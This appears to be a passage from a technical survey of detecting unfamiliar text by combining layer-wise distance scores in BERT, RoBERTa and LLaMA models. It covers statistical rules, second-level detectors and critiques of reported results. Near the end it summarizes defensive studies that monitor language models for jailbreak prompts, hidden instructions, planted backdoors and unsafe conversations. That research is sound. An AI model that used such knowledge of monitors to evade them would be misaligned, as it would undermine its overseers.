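The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using several layers, because the single-layer baseline also gives the SVM a different input, a raw vector of 768 numbers instead of a Mahalanobis distance. The comparison with Euclidean distances is cleaner and shows that correcting for spread matters a lot on CLINC150. On SST, one layer might have been enough, since Uppaal and colleagues got almost perfect results across sources using the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer of RoBERTa-base without fine-tuning.

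Xu and colleagues then trained the encoders further, again without class labels. One variant continued the original pretraining on the familiar texts, predicting hidden words in them. The other was trained to distinguish the familiar texts from an equal number of sentences taken from Wikipedia and books.

| Further training, with 12 Mahalanobis distances | SST, BERT | SST, RoBERTa | CLINC150, BERT | CLINC150, RoBERTa |
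|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| Filling in hidden words | 0.936 | 0.999 | 0.778 | 0.801 |
| Separating familiar text from public text | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| Both | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.844 |

The second variant already produces a classifier of familiar and unfamiliar text, but its class probabilities detected OOD text poorly, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.74. The training evidently improved the vectors more than it improved the classifier's ability to recognize other kinds of OOD text.

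Even the best result on CLINC150 is far below the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues got from a RoBERTa classifier trained with the intent labels. When the OOD requests come from the same source as the familiar ones, training with labels for the familiar classes helps more than using every layer. The single-layer detector accepted a request for help with algebra, apparently because many familiar requests also begin with "can you tell me how to", but the combined detector caught it. Like LaCL, the combined detector accepted the question about the best oil for chicken.

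### Replacing scores with ranks

Standardizing works best if the scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A rank avoids that assumption. Take $n$ held-out familiar texts and count how many score at least as high as the new text $x$ at layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_\ell(x_i)\ge s_\ell(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If the new text is familiar, the p-value $p_\ell$ is at most 0.05 about 5 percent of the time, whatever the scale of the layer's scores. With 999 held-out texts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so scores of six and ten deviations may get the same p-value.

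Fisher's and Simes' rules are two common ways to combine $L$ p-values. With $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(L)}$ as the sorted values, they compute

$$F=-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell,\qquad S=\min_i\frac{L\,p_{(i)}}{i}$$

Fisher's rule adds up the evidence from all layers. If the layers are independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom for familiar texts. Simes' rule is sensitive to a few very small p-values, and $S$ is the combined p-value.

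The text from the three-layer example has p-values of about 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5. Fisher's rule combines these into a p-value of 0.011 and Simes' rule into one of 0.003, so both flag the text at the 5 percent level. For a text with a p-value of 0.1 at all three layers, Fisher's rule gives 0.032 and flags it, while Simes' rule gives 0.1 and does not.

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, compared Fisher's and Simes' rules on images. They used the 18 combinations from Lee and colleagues and started from p-values for the separate channels of each layer. Fisher's rule across layers detected an average of 96.4 percent of OOD images at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 95.3 percent for Simes' rule. In three other versions of the detector, Fisher's rule led by 3 to 10 points. Haroush and colleagues take this as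 a sign that abnormality tends to spread through the network's layers. The best single layer they tried detected only 64.7 percent.

They also converted Mahalanobis scores into p-values and combined them by Fisher's rule. The p-values put the layers on one scale, but they can't correct a poor covariance estimate. The average detection rate was 86.7 percent with a shared covariance and 74.2 percent with a separate covariance for each class. In three tests with CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, the version with separate covariances detected no OOD images.

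Using every layer was not always best. Giving the last layer more weight in Fisher's sum improved detection when the OOD images resembled the familiar ones (one set was CIFAR-10 and the other CIFAR-100), but it made detection worse overall.

### False alarms when layers agree

Fisher's rule assumes that the layers are independent. When they are correlated, its false-alarm rate no longer matches the target. With 12 layers and a 5 percent target, the rule flags a text when $F$ exceeds 36.4. If the layers agree perfectly, every p-value equals the same number $p$, and $F=-24\ln p$ exceeds 36.4 whenever $p$ is below 0.22. The detector then wrongly flags 22 percent of familiar texts, because it counts one piece of evidence 12 times. Simes' rule gives exactly $p$ in this case and keeps the rate at 5 percent. Real layers fall between independence and perfect agreement.

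*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) identifies the assumption of independence as the weakness of Fisher's rule and offers the harmonic mean of the p-values as an alternative for dependent layers. *p-DkNN* (2022) uses the ordinary average because it assumes strong dependence between layers. The average is safe but can miss a single very unusual layer, as it does for the three-layer text, where it is 0.33. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) tries both Fisher's rule and one based on the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that correlation between layers has little effect on small combined p-values.

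Haroush and colleagues keep Fisher's sum but replace the chi-squared threshold with one computed from the values of $F$ on familiar images held out of training. With 12 perfectly correlated layers, the threshold would rise from 36.4 to 71.9 and the false-alarm rate would return to 5 percent.

Recalibrating corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't recover the lost sensitivity. Correlation makes $F$ vary more among familiar inputs, so an unfamiliar one has to deviate further to stand out. Haroush and colleagues suspect that this is why their detector did relatively poorly on DenseNet, where even distant layers were correlated. They also tried grouping layers with low correlation, using Fisher's rule within each group and Simes' rule across groups, but this helped only marginally. AUROC reflects the loss of sensitivity but not a wrong threshold, so a good AUROC doesn't show that the false-alarm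 rate is as intended.

No text study appears to have tested these rules on layer scores for OOD detection. The closest is *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025), which computes p-values for several scores by comparing them with those of prompts that did not lead to hallucinations. It combines the p-values with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which compares sorted p-values with rising thresholds much as Simes' rule does. This version allows any dependence between the scores, but with 12 scores it makes every threshold 3.1 times stricter than under independence.

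## Treating the layer scores as a new data point

Sums, weighted sums and combined p-values all reduce the layer scores to one number with a simple formula. A more flexible approach treats the layer-score vector, the list of one text's scores from the first layer to the last, as a data point with 12 coordinates. An ordinary anomaly detector can then learn what these vectors look like for the training texts and check whether a new text's vector is similar. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, a 2023 preprint published in final form in 2024, proposes this method, which doesn't require OOD examples or choosing a layer.

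### The algorithm

The method starts from a fine-tuned classifier with $L$ layers and $C$ classes, and one type of layer score, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

1. For a text $x$, compute the score $s_{\ell,y}(x)$ at every layer $\ell$ and for every class $y$. This gives a table of $L\times C$ numbers.
2. Do the same for the training texts. For each class $y$, collect the layer-score vectors that its own texts get when measured against class $y$. These are the reference vectors.
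3. Fit one anomaly detector $A_y$ to the reference vectors of each class.
4. Apply each detector to the new text's scores for that class, and keep the lowest result:

$$s(x)=\min_{y}\,A_y\big(s_{1,y}(x),\dots,s_{L,y}(x)\big)$$

5. Flag the text if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which one usually sets so that 95 percent of the training texts pass.

With 12 layers and 150 intents, step 1 produces 1,800 scores for each text, and the 150 second-level detectors each use 12 of them. The minimum is taken across classes, as at a single layer, because a familiar text only needs to resemble one class. The maximum-cosine score compares a text with the whole training set instead of one class, so each text has a single vector of 12 numbers, according to the published description.

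The second-level detector can be any method that finds outliers. The researchers tried isolation forests, the local outlier factor, and the same three distance scores they used at the layers.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest. To build one tree, the program takes a random sample of the reference vectors, picks a layer at random, and cuts the sample at a random value between the lowest and highest scores at that layer. It then cuts each part again, choosing a new random layer and value each time, until each vector is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. A new vector follows the cuts down the tree, and an unusual one tends to end up alone after fewer cuts than a typical one.

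If $h(x)$ is the number of cuts, averaged over many trees, and $c(n)$ is the average number needed for a sample of $n$ vectors, the standard score is

$$A(x)=2^{-h(x)/c(n)}$$

For samples of 256 vectors, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A text scores 0.5 if isolating it takes 10.2 cuts, and 0.76 if it takes four.

The example text from the previous section scored 80, 60 and 800 at its three layers, while familiar texts average 50, 60 and 800, with standard deviations of 5, 6 and 100. If an isolation forest cuts layer 1 at 60, only about 2 percent of the training texts remain with the new text. The larger scores at layer 3 don't dominate, because each cut uses a single layer and falls within that layer's range. Multiplying all of one layer's scores by ten wouldn't change the result, so the scores don't need to be standardized.

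The method has two weaknesses. All cuts lie within the range of the reference vectors, so a score far beyond that range gets the same result as one just outside it. And because each cut looks at only one layer, a forest is not very sensitive to unusual combinations of ordinary scores. Suppose the scores at two layers have a correlation of 0.8, and a text scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean at one layer and 1.5 below it at the other. Each score is ordinary on its own, but the pair is very unusual, with a Mahalanobis distance of 4.7.

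### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ nearest reference vectors of $x$, and let $d_k(x')$ be the distance from $x'$ to its own $k$-th neighbor. The method first defines a "reachability" distance, which prevents very small distances from making the result unstable, and then a density:

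$$r(x,x')=\max\{d_k(x'),\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\},\qquad \mathrm{dens}(x)=\left(\frac1k\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}r(x,x')\right)^{-1}$$

The score is the average density of the neighbors divided by the density of the point itself:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}\frac{\mathrm{dens}(x')}{\mathrm{dens}(x)}$$

(The appendix of *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* prints the density without the reciprocal, which would make isolated points look normal.)

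If the neighbors are about 1 unit from one another and the new point is 5 units from all of them, LOF is 5. If the neighbors are also 5 units apart, LOF is 1 and the point counts as normal. This helps if a class contains several groups of texts, some with tightly clustered scores and others with scattered ones. But LOF normally uses Euclidean distance, so it has the scale problem that an isolation forest avoids. In the three-layer example, ordinary differences of 100 or so at layer 3 would hide the deviation of 30 at layer 1.

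### Using the distance scores a second time

The Mahalanobis distance is much easier to estimate at the second level. A covariance matrix over 12 layers has 78 distinct entries instead of 295,296, so 100 training texts per class are usually enough. With $m$ as the mean of the reference vectors and $S$ as their covariance, the distance is

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(s-m)^\top S^{-1}(s-m)}$$

The three-layer text has standardized deviations of $(6,0,0)$. Its distance is 6 if the layers are independent and 11.2 if every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.8. The distance grows because, with that correlation, a familiar text that scores average at layers 2 and 3 should also score close to average at layer 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.54. A deviation of 6 is 11.2 times as large. Correlation between layers makes an isolated jump easier to detect with this distance, although it made the same jump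 harder to detect from the average of the scores.

The average score works better than the Mahalanobis distance if a text deviates a little at every layer. With deviations of $(2,2,2)$ and a correlation of 0.8, the Mahalanobis distance is 2.15. For three Gaussian layers, 5 percent of familiar texts have a distance above 2.80, so a detector with that false-alarm rate accepts the text as familiar. The average score is also 2.15 standard deviations above its mean, but its one-sided threshold is only 1.64, so it would catch the text. The Mahalanobis distance has a higher threshold because it increases with deviations in every direction, including downward.

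A second-level detector can therefore flag a text for being too close to the training data. This could be useful because a long text can have an unusually small distance if the training texts are short, as the section on token averaging showed. A single layer score makes such a text look very familiar, but its layer-score vector is still unusual.

Cosine similarity considers only the direction of the layer-score vector, so it can't distinguish a text whose scores are twice the normal size at every layer from a normal one. Layers with large scores also dominate it. The vectors $(80,60,800)$ and $(50,60,800)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9993, so the jump at layer 1 almost disappears. Rank-weighted depth has a similar problem, since layer 3 dominates most random projections. Depth's main weakness at a single layer was that random directions could miss a narrow axis, but this is less likely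 with 12 coordinates than with 768.

### Results on MILTOOD-C

The table gives the overall averages on MILTOOD-C, the benchmark in four languages. FPR95 is here the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged.

| Second-level detector | AUROC, Mahalanobis layer scores | FPR95 | AUROC, cosine layer scores | FPR95 | AUROC, depth layer scores | FPR95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (last layer only) | 0.92 | 25% | 0.92 | 22% | 0.66 | 79% |
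| Isolation forest | 0.94 | 19% | 0.94 | 12% | 0.89 | 34% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.87 | 39% | 0.93 | 20% | 0.82 | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 27% | 0.93 | 20% | 0.81 | 50% |
| Maximum cosine | 0.88 | 32% | 0.98 | 4% | 0.89 | 28% |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.81 | 44% | 0.99 | 2% | 0.82 | 43% |
| None (oracle layer) | 0.95 | | 0.97 | | 0.90 | |

The isolation forest is the only second-level detector that beats the last layer with each of the three layer scores. It averages 0.92 across them, compared with 0.84 for the last layer and 0.94 for the oracle. With the depth score, it recovers nearly all the performance lost by choosing a poor layer. With the Mahalanobis distance, it improves on the last layer by only 0.02, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.10 across dataset pairs.

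The results with Mahalanobis layer scores fit the idea that differences in scale between layers cause much of the trouble. The two detectors unaffected by a layer's scale, the isolation forest and the Mahalanobis distance, score 0.94 and 0.90. The three scale-dependent detectors score between 0.81 and 0.88, and the plain mean of the layers scores 0.74. With cosine layer scores, which have fixed limits, the detectors rank quite differently.

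The last-layer averages seem to cover only the English pairs, so the fairest comparison uses those pairs alone. On them, the isolation forest on Mahalanobis scores reaches an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR95 of 16 percent. Its AUROC is 0.88 in French and 0.85 in Spanish, still far better than the plain mean of the layers.

The averages probably leave out the datasets with the most classes. The final version of the study describes tasks with up to 150 classes and the 2023 preprint describes tasks with up to 77, but the overall results are the same in both versions. The published list of dataset pairs also includes no dataset with more than 77 classes.

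To see which layers the forest relied on, the researchers computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. They used a BERT classifier of emotions in online comments, with either newsgroup posts or sentence pairs from RTE as the OOD text. Different layers mattered for the two kinds of text, and neither the last layer nor the logits mattered most for either. Because isolation forests are built randomly, they repeated the analysis with ten seeds. Some layers changed rank, but unimportant layers stayed unimportant.

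### Why each class needs its own detector

The researchers also tried a simpler design that joins all 1,800 scores into one vector and fits a single detector to it. It usually worked much worse. With the isolation forest, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.75 for Mahalanobis layer scores and from 0.94 to 0.84 for cosine. LOF had an AUROC of 0.50 with all three layer scores and almost no variation, so it probably gave nearly every text the same score.

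One likely reason is that most of the 1,800 numbers are irrelevant. For a request about a lost card, 12 of them describe its distance from the right intent, while the other 1,788 describe its distances from wrong intents, which can vary a lot among ordinary requests. A single Mahalanobis detector would also have to estimate a covariance matrix with 1.6 million distinct entries.

Depth layer scores appear to be an exception. With a single detector, the AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.91 for the isolation forest and from 0.81 to 0.93 for the Mahalanobis distance. However, the gain comes from English, where the single Mahalanobis detector scored 0.99, compared with 0.60 in French.

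The English figure is also doubtful. Its standard deviation over pairs is 0.02, but the benchmark includes two pairs built from the same TREC questions, on which no detector should do better than guessing, which scores 0.5. If those two of the 110 English pairs score 0.5 and all the others score 1, the standard deviation is already about 0.07. So either the average leaves out some pairs, or the detector was picking up something other than unfamiliarity.

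### Time and memory

The second level adds little time. The study reports the following overhead for a single text:

| Way of combining the layers | Time per text |
|---|---:|
| Mean | 0.03 ms |
| Maximum cosine | 0.14 ms |
| Local outlier factor | 0.50 ms |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.57 ms |
| Isolation forest | 1.14 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.82 ms |

The figure for the Mahalanobis distance must reflect the implementation more than the method, since computing a distance over 12 numbers takes fewer than 200 multiplications.

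Memory is a greater concern, because the detector needs the means and covariances, or the reference texts, at every layer. With one covariance matrix per class, 150 classes and 12 layers require about 530 million numbers, or 2.1 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sharing one matrix per layer reduces this to 14 megabytes. Cosine scores for 15,000 training texts require 138 million numbers, or about 550 megabytes. The reference vectors add only 12 numbers per training text.

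Cosine scores also slow the preparation, which happens only once. To build the reference vectors, the program compares every training text with every other at each layer, which takes up to 2.7 billion comparisons for 15,000 texts.

### Are the near-perfect cosine results right?

Combining cosine layer scores by depth gives an AUROC of 0.99, above the oracle's 0.97. When the scores are combined by cosine similarity instead, the average is 0.98 in English and exactly 1.00 in French and Spanish, with no variation across 54 dataset pairs. One of those pairs compares Spanish tweets with other Spanish tweets.

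A second-level detector can in principle beat the oracle, because it combines all the layers and can also flag scores that are too low, while the oracle reads a single layer and counts only large distances as unusual. Uppaal and colleagues also detected text from a new source almost perfectly, using an encoder without fine-tuning. Still, it is surprising that cosine scores that average 0.92 at the last layer become almost flawless when combined.

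The published method does not fully specify how the researchers scored the training texts. They define the reference vectors as the scores of every training text against the training set. Under a literal reading, each text is its own nearest neighbor, with a cosine similarity of 1 and a score of $-1$ at every layer, so all the reference vectors are identical. Neither version of the study mentions excluding a text from its own comparison or setting aside separate texts for this step.

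But identical reference vectors could not have produced the reported results. An isolation forest can't split identical points, so it would give every text the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5, not 0.94. Depth would fail as well, because all the reference vectors would be on the same side of a new text in every projection, so its depth would be 0 whether or not it was familiar. The program must therefore have done something that the written method doesn't describe, perhaps leaving each reference text out of its own comparison or using held-out texts.

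Another possible error would be to test the detector on familiar texts that were also in the training set. Each of these texts would match its own copy exactly and so look perfectly familiar. But the last-layer cosine score would then have been almost perfect too, and it was only 0.92.

A further inconsistency concerns the classes. If cosine scores ignore classes, each text has one layer-score vector $s$. Let $r_i$ be the reference vectors. When cosine similarity also does the combining, taking the minimum over classes gives

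$$\min_y\Big(-\max_{i\in y}\cos(s,r_i)\Big)=-\max_i\cos(s,r_i)$$

The right-hand side is the score from a single detector for all classes, so the two designs should have exactly the same AUROC. The study reports 0.98 for separate detectors and 0.51 for a single one, so at least one of these figures must come from a different calculation, such as one that measures cosine similarity to each class separately.

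Only the code could settle these questions. The preprint said it would be published, but the final version no longer lists it among the paper's contributions, and no public repository appears to exist. Nobody seems to have replicated the results independently either, so the 0.99 needs checking before anyone relies on it. The isolation forest's gain with Mahalanobis scores is more plausible, because it is modest and the result is still below the oracle, but it comes from the same experiments.

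### Training texts score too well

Mahalanobis layer scores have a similar problem, because the detector measures the training texts against a mean and covariance estimated partly from those same texts. Suppose a class has 2,000 Gaussian training texts and its own covariance matrix. The training texts have an average squared distance of about 768, but new texts of the same kind average about 1,250. A second-level detector that learns only from the training texts would flag nearly every new text as unusual at every layer. The AUROC might not fall, since familiar and unfamiliar new texts both lie farther from the reference vectors, but a threshold set on the training texts would cause far too many false alarms.

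The reference vectors of small classes contain no information. If a class has $N$ training texts, with $N$ no larger than 768, its covariance matrix has no inverse. A program can use the pseudo-inverse instead, which ignores directions in which the texts don't vary. Every training text then normally has a squared distance of exactly $N-1$ at every layer. In a class of 100 requests, for example, every reference vector would contain the number 99 twelve times.

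The solution is to compute the reference vectors from texts that were not used to fit the layer scores. If there are too few texts for that, one can divide them into five parts and score each part with means and covariances computed from the other four. With cosine scores, it is enough to check for duplicates and exclude each text from the search for its own nearest neighbor.

### A shrunken covariance across layers

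A newer method uses the second-level Mahalanobis distance and corrects part of this bias. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how much a text's vector changes from one layer to the next, instead of measuring the vector at each layer. With $h_\ell$ as the last token's vector at layer $\ell$, they compute

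$$\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell,\qquad s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ hold the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over 200 ordinary texts. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates, so it needs no large covariance matrix. The subtraction removes the content that neighboring layers share and leaves only what the later layer changed.

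Min and colleagues then standardize the scores at each layer and combine them with the Mahalanobis distance $D$ from above. Their models have 28 to 48 layers, and 200 texts are too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix of that size. They therefore shrink the matrix using the Ledoit-Wolf method, which estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data.

Shrinkage matters most when layers are nearly duplicates. Suppose three layers have correlations of 0.99, and a text deviates by half a standard deviation at one of them and not at all at the others. Its distance is 4.1, above the 5 percent threshold of 2.80, so the detector flags it for a tiny difference between layers that could be an estimation error. With a shrinkage of $\alpha=0.1$, the distance falls to 1.2. However, shrinkage also makes some real differences between layers harder to detect.

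To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out one of the 200 texts at a time, estimate the covariance across layers from the other 199, and score the omitted text. The threshold is the value that 10 percent of these scores exceed. Leaving each text out prevents it from lowering its own score by contributing to the covariance. But they don't recompute $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ each time, so the layer scores of the 200 texts may still be slightly too low.

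## Layers and tokens in decoder language models

Most large language models are decoders, which have no CLS token. The usual replacement is the last token, because only its vector can reflect the whole input. The detector of Min and colleagues uses this token. In the request "Why did my card stop working yesterday?", the vector for "card" reflects only "Why did my card", while the vector for the last token can reflect the full question.

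Averaging all the tokens is still possible, but it tends to count the beginning of a text more heavily than the end. As a crude model, suppose each token's vector is the plain average of the words up to that point. The mean of these $n$ vectors then gives word $k$ a weight of

$$w_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac1j$$

In a ten-word text, the first word has a weight of 0.29 and the last word 0.01. The imbalance is smaller in practice because tokens keep more of their own content.

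The last token has a different weakness. The model predicts the next word from this token's last-layer vector, so training shapes the vector for that prediction. Many requests on different subjects end in a question mark and are likely to be followed by similar words, so the last layer can lose some information about the subject without making predictions worse. This suggests that earlier layers may be better for detection, but doesn't show that they are.

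### Extreme values at the first token

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in these models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median size was 0.2 and the largest value was 2,622. The extreme values always occur in the same two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and fade in the last layers.

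Newer models also have massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms a common mechanism behind them in six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting vectors as nearly constant across layers, so they work like fixed parameters of the model.

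A value $c$ at the first token adds $c/n$ to the mean of $n$ tokens. The two extreme values in LLaMA2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507, so in a text of 20 tokens they add 128 and −75 to the mean. If the other coordinates of the mean are about 0.2 in size, two texts with nothing else in common have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

The Mahalanobis distance subtracts the training mean, which would remove a constant offset, but $c/n$ changes with the length of the text. In reviews of 200 to 300 tokens, the first of these coordinates lies between about 8.5 and 12.8. In a review of 20 tokens it is 128, so a detector fitted on the longer reviews would flag the short one for its length alone.

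The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the average. If the tokenizer puts the same start marker before every text, this loses no useful information, because the marker attends only to itself and so always has the same vector. In models like LLaMA2-7B, the average should also leave out the first period or line break.

Last-token pooling mostly avoids the problem, but if a one-sentence request ends in a period, its last token is also its first period and may carry the extreme values. The last token of a question would not. Placing every text in a template with an early line break and a fixed ending avoids this difference. These predictions are based on the size of the values, and the detection studies below don't test them.

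### Evidence from OOD detection

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token at the last hidden layer. Without fine-tuning, the models detected text from other datasets almost perfectly. With SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, AUROCs were at least 0.990 for both Mahalanobis and cosine distance.

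New classes were harder to detect. Liu and colleagues split the banking intents of CLINC150 in half and used one half as OOD text, then did the same with the travel intents:

| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
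| LLaMA-65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.978 |

Fine-tuning the smallest model helped detection about as much as using a model nine times its size. Liu and colleagues trained it to write the name of the class, which keeps the task close to predicting the next word. When they replaced the word-prediction step with a classifier and trained on SST-2, the model overfitted more and every detector did worse. How much fine-tuning damages the last layer therefore depends partly on the training task.

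Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to how widely LLaMA's vectors are spread. The average cosine similarity between CLINC150 requests was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large. But tightly clustered vectors can still allow good detection, because detection only requires the similarities to be in the right order. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.998 using cosine distance, the same as LLaMA-7B.

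This study shows that the last token at the last layer is enough to detect unfamiliar text when it comes from a clearly different source. It did not compare layers or pooling methods, so it does not show whether another layer would work better for detecting new classes.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether OOD detection can help monitor large language models. They trained a guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe and tested it on seven kinds of misbehavior absent from its training data. With Gemma 2 9B and a threshold that flags 1 percent of safe familiar conversations, the guard alone caught an average of 38.8 percent of the unsafe conversations. Adding a Mahalanobis distance computed at the guard's final layer raised this to 44.8 percent.

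These percentages measure how many unsafe conversations the whole system catches, so they can't be compared with AUROCs for OOD detection. The distance worked better with the guard's vectors than with those of a pretrained model. But in a guard built on Qwen2.5-32B, some kinds of misbehavior lay close to the familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's vectors can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training data.

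For pooling, the closest comparison is the one in *Text-ADBench*, described earlier, where the last token usually beat the mean in larger decoders.

*AdaptiveGuard* fine-tunes GPT-2, a decoder with 12 layers and 137 million parameters, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The classifier uses the last token's vector at the last layer. The detector averages the vectors of all the tokens one layer earlier, which avoids the vector that fine-tuning shapes most directly. The detector flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer class exceeds a threshold.

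The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreak prompts, which use ten techniques to get around a model's safety rules, and 954 ordinary prompts. The detector caught 95.5 percent of the jailbreaks with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, and 96.8 percent of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5 percent of them instead of the intended 1 percent. As in encoders, a threshold set on training texts can be too low.

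*AdaptiveGuard* compares the Mahalanobis distance with three other scores but doesn't compare layers or pooling methods, so its good results don't show that the second-to-last layer or mean pooling is the best choice. The model was also trained on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar text, which probably made new jailbreak prompts easier to detect. Length may have helped too, because the ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters and many jailbreak templates are much longer.

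### Middle layers in other tasks

The best-known evidence for using middle layers is *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested every layer of several models as a source of text embeddings for 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

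None of the tasks was OOD detection. A good embedding for clustering places texts of similar meaning close together, but a detector may also need embeddings that reflect differences in style or length. In a side experiment closer to OOD detection, Skean and colleagues replaced words with random tokens. This made the vectors within a text more varied, especially in the first few layers of Pythia-410M, so an early layer may be better for detecting gibberish.

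They also found that Pythia's token vectors occupy fewer directions in the middle layers, and interpret this as the model filtering out unneeded detail. First tokens with extremely long vectors could produce the same pattern. Their measure, an entropy, depends on how the vectors' total squared length is distributed over directions. If one of 100 tokens has a vector 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for 99 percent of that total, and the entropy is close to zero however varied the other tokens are. Low entropy in a middle layer therefore doesn't by itself show that the layer has discarded information.

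In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) used the Mahalanobis distance at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to find wrong or poor answers, which need not be unfamiliar text. Their evaluation score is 0 for a method that rejects answers at random and 1 for one that rejects the worst answers first.

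Distances computed from the mean vector of an answer scored close to zero or below on nearly all the datasets, and usually did best at the last layer. Computing a distance for each generated token and averaging the distances worked much better, and this method usually did best in the middle layers.

The two methods differ by exactly one term. With the same center $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $\bar z$ as the mean of the token vectors $z_j$,

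$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_j-\mu)=(\bar z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar z-\mu)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j-\bar z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_j-\bar z)$$

Mean pooling discards the last term, which measures how widely the tokens scatter around their own mean. The covariances also differ in practice, because the token method estimates $\Sigma$ from tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues fit it only on tokens from good answers, which improved results by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. They also score only generated tokens, so the extreme values at the start of the prompt don't enter the average.

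To combine layers, they treat the layer scores as a vector, as in the previous section, but train on answers of known quality:

1. Divide the training answers into two parts, and estimate the means and covariances from the first.
2. Compute the layer scores of the second part, which avoids scoring answers with statistics estimated from those same answers.
3. Reduce each layer-score vector to its ten main components, because scores at different layers are highly correlated.
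4. Fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality from these components.
5. Estimate the means and covariances again from all the training answers.

The strongest versions subtract a distance to background text from each score and add the answer's probability as an input. One had the best average rank of 14 methods on Llama, but its learned weights transferred poorly. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on other datasets, its result on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 for answer probability alone. Weights learned on one kind of OOD text could also fail on another.

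No 2026 study seems to have compared all the layers and several pooling methods for OOD detection on a current open-weight decoder. The closest results suggest that no single layer would be best in every case. Min and colleagues found the strongest signals in early layers for jailbreaks, in middle layers for instructions hidden in a document, and usually in later layers for planted backdoors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained classifiers on labelled examples and also found that the best layer and pooling depended on the behavior and the data. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier studies of layers measured very different things, and proposes a common set of measurements for embedding models and base language models.

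### Estimating 8.4 million numbers

A layer can also look bad because the detector has too few examples to estimate the covariance of its vectors. LLaMA-7B's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so their covariance matrix has 8,390,656 distinct entries, 28 times as many as for RoBERTa-base. With one mean for all the data, the matrix can be inverted only with at least 4,097 examples. If $C$ classes have separate means and share the covariance matrix, the minimum is $4096+C$.

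Having just enough examples is not good enough. For Gaussian data with $d$ dimensions and $N$ examples, let $\gamma=d/N$. When $d$ and $N$ are both large, estimation error has these approximate effects:

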